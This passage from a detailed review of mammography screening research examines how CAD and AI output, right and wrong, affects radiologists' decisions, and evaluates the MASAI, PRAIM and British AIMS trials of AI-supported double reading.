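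False marks explain why CAD often did better in experiments than in clinics. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues gave 19 radiologists 120 cases, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer (*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, 2003). The radiologists identified 32.2% of the cancers without CAD and 42.1% when they reread the cases with it. But about a quarter of these cases were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in screening, so the radiologists had far more reason to heed a mark than they would in a clinic. Rereading the cases may also have helped, even without CAD.

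Other experiments found no gain. Taylor, Champness and colleagues, in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography*, found no significant difference between readers with and without prompts. They suggested that the reason was too many false prompts and too few correct ones on subtle cancers.

False marks cannot easily explain why CADET II's results differed from those of the American studies, because readers in both countries had to dismiss them. Newer software cannot easily explain the difference either. CADET II used later software than Fenton's first study, but Lehman and colleagues studied mammograms from before, during and after CADET II and also found that CAD did not help.

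In another American study, Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms from a practice that had switched from two readers to one reader with CAD. The recall rate fell from 11.9% to 10.6%, whereas in CADET II it rose with CAD. The type of double reading used for comparison could explain the difference if either of the two American readers could recall a woman without arbitration. Azavedo and colleagues rated Gromet's study as low quality, partly because it was retrospective. They considered CADET II better but still judged the evidence overall insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two.

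CADET II was also less precise than its totals of 198 and 199 cancers suggest. Azavedo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 percentage points fewer cancers detected with CAD to 6.6 points more. In routine English screening, 8.9% of cancers were found only by the second reader, so a programme could have lost most of that contribution by switching to CAD without the trial detecting the loss.

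The British result is therefore compatible with CAD giving a gain of around 4% over one unaided reader, which is the middle of Taylor and Potts's interval. Even that looks too high for American practice. The results of Lehman and colleagues are compatible with a gain in sensitivity of at most about one percentage point, unless radiologists used CAD mainly on the harder cases.

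## Experiments in which readers are shown wrong computer suggestions

Experimenters can separate the software's influence from the difficulty of the cases by choosing images on which the software is wrong and having people read them with and without it. Most such experiments test one reader at a time, so we can only calculate what they imply for two readers who see the same wrong output. Two studies, from Stockholm and Strasbourg, included a second reader.

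### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an early experiment by the City University London group that had modelled a single reader with CAD. The group gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with the marks from a CAD program. They chose the cases so that CAD had marked the right place on only 10 of the 30 cancers, only wrong places on 11, and nothing on nine. The readers knew the program from an earlier trial, where it had missed about three cancers in ten, and nobody told them it would do worse this time.

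The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out why, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, CAD marked the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, CAD marked only wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, CAD marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, CAD marked something | 92% | 87% |
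| Healthy, CAD marked nothing | 94% | 88% |

The unmarked cancers were much harder to detect. Even without CAD, readers' recall rate was 44 percentage points lower for these cancers than for the correctly marked ones. With CAD the gap was 60 points, and the extra 16 points are probably a fairer estimate of the harm than the raw difference of 25. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers could not randomise readers between the two groups because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

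Six senior readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were. From their answers, the researchers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film, including four of the unmarked ones. Among the other 24, readers had recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

A second reader using the same CAD marks would have added little on these cases. Seven of the nine unmarked cancers were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD. Two readers picked at random from the 20 would both have missed any one of the seven at least 80% of the time, although part of that overlap comes from the invisible cancers.

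Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could do harm. A reader might stop searching early, or might notice something doubtful and dismiss it because it has no mark. CAD's makers did not intend the second use, but it is understandable, because false marks are so common that a film with no marks could seem more informative than a film with some. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed its usual share of cancers, and five had found it more useful than before because it produced fewer distracting marks.

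The same group later reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had examined 180 cases with and without CAD and shown no significant change on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that this average combined two opposite effects. The group ranked the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy cases without CAD. With CAD, the 44 lowest-ranked readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) on the 45 easier cancers, most of which CAD had marked. The top six lost 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) on the 15 difficult cancers, most of which CAD had not marked.

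Without CAD, those six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others, so the loss cancelled their advantage. Some of the loss may be due to chance, since readers who score highest in one session tend to do less well in the next. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because a reader's rank was only weakly related to sensitivity. But they chose the dividing lines after seeing the results, and six readers is a very small group.

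### A simulated AI that was often wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, invented the AI's answers so that they could control the errors. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system, and asked them to rate each one on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious an image looks. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and that 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

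The last column of the table is a calculation for two radiologists with the same level of experience who receive the same wrong suggestion. It assumes their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. The study did not measure pairs.

| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Both of two readers wrong, given the same wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 64% |
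| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30% |

By the same calculation, both readers would be wrong in only 3–4% of cases when the suggestion is correct. When the suggestion is wrong, an inexperienced reader and a very experienced one would both be wrong in 44% of cases. Few of these cases would reach arbitration, since two readers who both accept the suggestion agree with each other.

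These figures overstate the harm in some respects. The left-hand column shows ratings made with correct suggestions, and the study had no unaided readings for comparison. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the loss of good advice with the effect of bad advice. The researchers also set the error rate high, at 30% of the last 40 cases, so readers using a better system would see wrong suggestions much less often. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always lead to a wrong recall decision.

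Readers in the study got 20% to 45% of cases right despite a wrong suggestion. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite these figures as the shares of cases in which readers followed the wrong suggestion, which considerably understates the influence of the suggestions.

### Experience protects better against false marks than missing ones

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than their less experienced colleagues, and two other studies found the same. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries on brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with and without AI.

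*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on invented cases. Early-stage trainees chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The trainees worked from written descriptions of findings, so the study cannot show whether AI changes what a reader notices on an image.

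Even experienced readers seem to miss more cancers when the AI fails to mark them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what appear to be the same readers as NHS screening programme staff with a median of 14 years' experience.

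The same readers became better at rejecting false alarms, with specificity rising from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. One likely reason is that the tool displayed a score beside each mark, so a low score could reassure a reader who already had doubts. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone. When they saw the AI's marks, which had scores of only 35% and 10%, two did.

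Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less intently at the missed cancers when they had AI. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These small changes seem unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by themselves. Readers probably also saw some of the cancers and dismissed them, which is the second mechanism Alberdi's group had proposed.

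All of these results concern cases where the software was wrong, and AI can still help on average if it is usually right. In a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms described by the Radiological Society of North America, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at the areas that contained real lesions.

### Two readers who both saw the AI's output

The closest test of a shared check is Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' Stockholm study, which used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each case, the second without seeing the first's decision, and two radiologists then discussed and decided every case that either reader had flagged. They did this once without AI and again at least six weeks later, when both readers could see the same AI score and marks.

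| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers neither reader flagged, out of 379 | 61 | 84 |
| Cancers recalled after discussion | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 124 | 53 |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it and recalled 16 that they had previously missed. Blinding the second reader to the first did not prevent this net loss in detection, since both saw the AI's output.

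The readers also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so the AI didn't necessarily make their judgement worse overall. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and its output seems to have moved both readers towards that standard. After seeing it, they changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative, a third of them from cancers, and only six from negative to positive. A real screening programme might accept some loss of sensitivity in return for so many fewer false alarms.

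The study also gives a reason to be cautious about every experiment of this kind. When these mammograms were first read, the screening radiologists recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. In the experiment, readers working without AI recalled 81% and 33%. Nobody had told them how many cancers to expect, but they probably noticed that there were a lot. Only three radiologists took part, two of whom also wrote the study, and the session with AI always came second.

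### An AI as the first reader in Strasbourg

In the Stockholm study, the second reader saw the AI's opinion but not the first reader's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) made the AI the first reader and showed its marks to a radiologist, who made the final decision. This is a primed check of the AI's work, with no second human reader.

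The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI program, Breast-SlimView, each marked every case as a first reader. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether a second reader saw marks from the AI or from one of the five radiologists and, separately, whether the second reader knew which. All marks appeared as plain boxes, so their style did not reveal their source. The second reader could accept a mark, dismiss it or add a new one, and there was no arbitration.

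The researchers had adjusted the AI to find about as many cancers as the average first reader, but at that setting it produced many more false alarms.

| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity after second reader | Specificity alone | Specificity after second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

(The paper's abstract presents 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's own performance, but according to the results section they describe the final decisions.)

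The second readers mainly found more cancers when they followed a radiologist. When they followed the AI, they removed many false alarms but barely raised sensitivity. The final decision was correct for 85.0% of breasts when a radiologist read first and 80.8% when the AI did.

Sensitivity rose only slightly after the AI because second readers distrusted its marks. They dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked 13 times, but never one that a radiologist had marked. The AI read first in about 184 of the 368 readings of breasts with cancer, so these dismissals lowered sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. Without them, sensitivity would have been around 92%, slightly higher than after a radiologist. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. The researchers suggest that frequent false alarms may have worn the readers down, as happens with alerts in hospital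 software.

Combining both kinds of first reader shows how second readers responded to right and wrong opinions.

| First reader's opinion | Readings | Second reader's decision was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Passed a healthy breast | 998 | 943 (94%) |

Second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed and only 4% of those that the first reader had found. The formula for joint misses gives a correlation of about 0.6. Hard cases must account for some of this correlation, and anchoring perhaps for some more. The study cannot show how much each contributed, because it had no group of second readers who worked without seeing the first reader's marks.

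More encouragingly, Sossavi and colleagues stress that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI, after adjusting for whether that opinion was right (odds ratio 2.14, 1.45 to 3.15). They conclude that radiologists examine an AI's opinion more critically than a colleague's.

Another explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over macrocalcifications, coarse deposits of calcium that are usually harmless, but only 21% of those over benign masses. A radiologist would seldom raise a false alarm over macrocalcifications, so radiologists' false alarms may have been more convincing, whether second readers thought they came from a colleague or the AI. The study randomly concealed the first reader's identity, which could help to separate these explanations, but the paper's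 main models do not test whether the AI's advantage depended on this concealment.

Knowing who had read first seemed to help. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. These appear to be percentages of all cases, including those with no error to correct. The abstract attributes the improvement to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the comparison also includes cases in which readers learned that it was a radiologist.

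The results would probably differ in a real programme. Nearly 40% of the women had cancer, compared with under 1% in screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. Even after the researchers reweighted the results to a realistic cancer rate, second readers would have recalled 16.8% of women when the first reader was a radiologist and 20.8% when it was the AI, while English programmes recall about 4%. Screening had detected every cancer in the sample, so none were interval cancers. The comparison between AI and human first readers is still fair for these four radiologists because assignment was random. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the software. The main result was unfavourable to its product, but this connection is a reason for more caution about the finding that readers are good at correcting the AI's mistakes.

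### Ways to reduce the effect of wrong output

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested two ways to reduce the effect of wrong AI results on radiologists. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions they also saw results from a pretend AI, which was wrong on 12 cases. Before one of these three sessions, the researchers told them that the AI's results would not be kept in the patient's file. In another, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "abnormal".

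| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "normal" | False alarms when the AI result was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Both remedies helped a little, but neither came close to undoing the harm. The difference in missed cancers between keeping and not keeping the AI's result could be due to chance, as could the difference in false alarms with and without the box.

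Even the clearer differences come from very few decisions. The researchers analysed results from five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had realised the cover story was false, and only four of the cancers had a wrong "normal" result. The fall from 33.0% to 20.7% represents two or three decisions out of 20. Every radiologist also did the session with boxes last, when they were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time. Practice is at least as plausible an explanation for the fall as the boxes, which did not appear on those four images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images left readers with more energy to search the unmarked ones.

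Better evidence supports having people judge the image before they see the software's marks. In a laboratory search task, people who had to search first missed fewer targets than those who saw the marks immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them in only 34% of trials, so this was a less effective way to use the software. Even if two screening readers both searched first, the software's output could still lead both of them to drop a correct recall. A programme would therefore need to record the initial decisions and send a case to arbitration if either reader dropped a recall after seeing the output.

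In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD before they started had no effect, but a stronger warning with instructions reduced over-reliance, including when targets were rarer. Both this and the search-first experiment were laboratory studies, and screening readers who see thousands of images a year might stop heeding a warning.

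According to RSNA, Dratsch has proposed other remedies, including showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these, and other results give some reason to doubt them. The Nottingham readers saw a score beside each AI mark and still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Bernstein's radiologists were still misled by wrong results, although they believed that the researchers would compare their performance with that of their colleagues. Neither study had a comparison group without these measures, so the measures may still have prevented some errors.

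The simplest way to stop one wrong output from misleading two people is to show it to only one of them, as with the mixed pair in the earlier invented example, but none of these experiments tested this.

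## The MASAI trial: AI output shown to every reader

In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), every radiologist reading for the AI group saw the AI's output, and screening did not get worse. They found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without AI, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. MASAI is the strongest evidence that a shared aid does not have to do harm, because it randomised more than 100,000 women in ordinary screening and counted the interval cancers.

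### How the AI score decided the number of readers

The trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden, where women have a mammogram every 18 months to two years from the age of 40. After each mammogram, the hospital's image software randomly assigned the woman to the AI group or the control group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened next in the AI group:

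1. A commercial program, Transpara, gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist saw the score in the worklist and again beside the images.
4. The radiologist read the images without marks and then, if the score was 8 or more, turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. Each mark had its own score from 1 to 98.
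5. If the score was 10, the second radiologist saw the same score and marks, and could also see the first radiologist's decision.
6. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The program also flagged about 1% of examinations as "extra high risk". The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

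In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The second radiologist could see the first one's decision there too, as is normal in that region.

The readers therefore first looked at the images after seeing the score but before seeing the marks. Lång and colleagues chose this order to "take advantage of the bias" that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk.

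Their interim report on the first 80,000 women shows how strongly the program concentrated the cancers.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Marks | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10, not extra high risk | 2,385 | Two | Yes | 72 |
| 10, extra high risk | 490 | Two | Yes | 136 |

More than half of the cancers came from the 490 women in the last row. But the table leaves out the cancers that the readers missed, and the score is much worse at picking those out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the same version of the program gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening but did no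 better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader, who would also have seen a reassuring score.

### What happened to the women

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers excluded 19 from the analysis. The figures on reading, recalls and cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

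| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Nearly all of the reduction in readings came from dropping the second radiologist for examinations with scores below 10. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but they estimated, assuming 50 examinations an hour, that the first 40,000 women in the AI group required 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's work.

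The trial mainly tested whether the AI workflow was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the workflow narrowly passed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range in absolute terms as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

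Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) attributes the 12% reduction to AI, but chance could easily have produced it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, describes the reduction as non-significant but still concludes that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of screening.

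The rise in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031), but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 and 355, although random allocation should have made the totals about equal. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Unless the groups differed by chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have appeared later or never, and each one raises the AI group's sensitivity. If the AI group had the same rate of cancer as the control group, its 82 interval cancers would correspond to a sensitivity of about 77%, a gain of 3 percentage points instead of nearly 7.

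### Early detection or overdiagnosis?

Some of those 65 cancers may have been harmless and needed no treatment. The interim report had already raised this concern because the AI group had 60 in situ cancers and the control group 38.

Hernström and colleagues replied with details of the cancers in the full trial. The AI group had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, but 12 of these were high-grade, nine intermediate and none low-grade. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The researchers argue that finding such cancers early should lead to fewer advanced ones later.

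This only partly answers the worry. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade and so the most likely to be harmless. But the AI group later had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the molecular types with a poorer outlook (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these as descriptive figures, so they are suggestive at best. The next screening round should be more informative, because if the AI group's extra cancers would have become apparent soon anyway, the control group should now have more cancers left to find.

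The AI group did worse on one type of cancer, invasive lobular, which can be subtle on a mammogram. Its readers found 31 of these cancers, and the control group's readers found 40. The difference could be chance, but CAD also had trouble with subtle parenchymal deformities in CADET II. Dense breasts do not seem to have been a weakness for the AI group. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

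### Objections and replies

Lång and colleagues thought the scores and marks had not caused a harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. That argument covers false alarms, but an AI can also lead a reader to miss a cancer. The interval cancers are better evidence about this, and they rule out a large increase in misses.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI had classed as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the final decision should stay with radiologists, who kept false alarms down. But some of the women the radiologists did not recall may have had cancer, as happened in Strasbourg when second readers dismissed correct AI marks.

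Readers may not stay this critical. The gain in detection was 20% in the interim report and 29% in the full trial, though Sánchez notes that the interim gain was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more, but chance could also explain the difference. If trust was the reason, it may not always help. Lång and colleagues warned that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely on AI too much.

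The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for. They rolled a die before each session to decide the group, which stopped them from choosing the one they preferred but not from reading one group more carefully. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, was one of the 16 readers and the only one who knew the interim results before enrolment ended.

Other critics have asked how far the results apply elsewhere. In 2023 an expert quoted by the British Science Media Centre called the interim results very encouraging but wanted many replications before anyone drew general conclusions. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the final results came from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. He also noted the lack of data on ethnicity, cost-effectiveness and long-term outcomes.

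The researchers accept most of this. They say an economic analysis is under way and that up to 35% of the women invited were of immigrant background. Lång and colleagues also expected differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists. That is a reason for caution, since 14 of the 16 readers had more than five years' experience and only those with more than two years could read alone. Less experienced readers might do worse, as they did when given wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

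### What MASAI can say about independence

Neither group in MASAI had independent readers. The control group's second readers could see the first decision, so the trial compared one kind of shared check with another. The Dutch results on blinding suggest that blinded pairs might have performed better than this control group, but the English results do not.

The AI group also differed from the control group in several ways. Most women had one reader instead of two, the readers saw the AI's scores and marks, the worklists separated high-risk from low-risk cases, and readers were told to recall the highest-risk women. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, so it cannot show which ones helped, or whether one did harm that the others outweighed.

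The trial is also weak evidence about whether the same AI output can mislead two readers at once. Two radiologists saw the AI's output for the same exam only when the score was 10, which already marked the exam as suspicious. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the images, so there was no second reader to mislead.

Researchers could test whether more independence would help by keeping the same triage but hiding the score and marks from one of the two radiologists who read each score-10 examination. This would affect only about 7% of women, but that group had 85% of the cancers found in the interim report. For the other women, the software could hide the score until the radiologist had recorded a first decision.

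Comparisons with other trials cannot replace such a test. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, could not see the AI's result while reading. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI in that trial raised detection by only 4%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from showing the AI's output to the readers, but they also mention the different software. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of these two trials and a Korean study, but advises against using the average because the three addressed different questions. The Korean study comes closer to isolating the effect of the display, because each mammogram had one reader, with or without AI. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI.

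### PRAIM: German radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM, a German study of AI in routine screening, included 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, a variety that MASAI lacked. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at those sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara, which makes the AI system, employed some of the authors.

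In German screening, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference discusses it if either finds it suspicious. In PRAIM, each radiologist could choose, case by case, between the usual viewer and one with AI. A radiologist who used the usual viewer did not see the AI's results, even if the other reader did. The AI group included 152,970 women for whom one reader used the AI viewer and 107,769 for whom both did. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

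The viewer tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist, before the radiologist opened them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which showed an alert and marked the area only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it. Readers could thus form their own view before seeing the safety net's alert, as in the search-first experiment, but not before seeing the "normal" tag.

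| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were about the same. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one.

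Radiologists could choose which viewer to use for each case. Some read the cases tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases, so without a correction AI would seem to find fewer cancers than it did. Eisemann and colleagues called the selection bias severe and changed their planned analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read the case and whether the AI had tagged it "normal". They gave most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with either viewer.

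Their checks are reassuring. Adding age, breast density and screening round did not change the result, and a placebo test, which should have found no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%. But the interval around it runs from about −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. If radiologists also chose the viewer according to how difficult a case looked, the "normal" tag would account for only part of that choice.

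The safety net led readers to change their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but some probably would have been found anyway, because the other radiologist could have flagged them separately.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. They still recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose examinations were tagged "normal", 20 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. That would take triage further than MASAI, in which at least one radiologist read every woman's examination. The calculation cannot include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists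 missed. Those will show up only as interval cancers, which the researchers planned to count after two to three years.

In PRAIM, one reader saw the AI's output in some pairs and both readers saw it in others, a difference that matters for independence. Eisemann and colleagues combined the two kinds of pair in the main comparison. Separating them would not settle which kind is better, because the radiologists' own choices determined whether a woman got one aided reader or two.

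## AI as a separate reader in British screening

In MASAI, every radiologist reading for the AI group saw the AI's output. When an AI works as a separate reader, the first human reader decides without seeing the AI's decision, which people see only if the case goes to arbitration. *Nature Cancer* published three British studies of such arrangements in March 2026. In the one that tested arbitration, readers flagged 70 more cancers when AI replaced the second human, but the gain fell to nine after arbitration.

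### How the AI performed alone

Two of the studies belong to the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) project, which evaluated a program made by Google. Google employed some of the researchers. The first study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the program on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five English services and compared its decisions with those human readers had made at the time.

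The sensitivity figures are based on every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next routine screen. The figures are all low because many of these cancers were not yet visible on the mammogram.

| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged for recall | 6.5% | 5.5% |
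| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the cancers found at the next screen. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% and the exact spot in 58%, so it correctly located only about one in seven of all interval cancers.

Comparing that 25% with the share of interval cancers that human readers flagged would be unfair to the humans. Screening had found none of these cancers, so a reader who had flagged one must have been overruled, or the follow-up tests must have missed it. Comparisons on cancers found at screening favor the humans, since human readers had to flag those cancers first. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Oberije and colleagues, 2023) covers a different AI program, which flagged 31.7% of British interval cancers, while first readers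 flagged 7.2%. Of the cancers that screening had found, first readers flagged 90.8% and the AI flagged 85.9%. Both biases probably contribute to these results.

Counting all cancers together is fairer and allows a comparison between the AI and a second human reader. Going by the AIMS detection rates, the AI flagged about 310 of the roughly 1,130 cancers that the first reader missed, and the second reader flagged about 120. The second reader could see the first reader's decision at four of the five services, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because second readers in England don't seem to copy decisions to pass a woman as normal. The AI also flagged more women overall, which explains some of its advantage.

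Even when the AI read separately, it missed many of the same cancers as the first reader. It flagged 27% of the cancers the first reader had missed, compared with the 54% expected if their misses were unrelated. Much of this shortfall must be due to cancers that nobody could have seen yet.

One human reader plus the AI found 231 cancers that two human readers missed, and missed 40 that the two humans found. These figures count a cancer as found if either reader flags it. In a real service, a case flagged by only one reader would go to arbitration first.

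### The arbitration study

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested that next step. They took 50,000 women from two London services and excluded 4,354 whose mammograms the AI could not process, such as women with implants, and 44 with unclear records. That left 45,602 women, whose cases the researchers put through two versions of the process:

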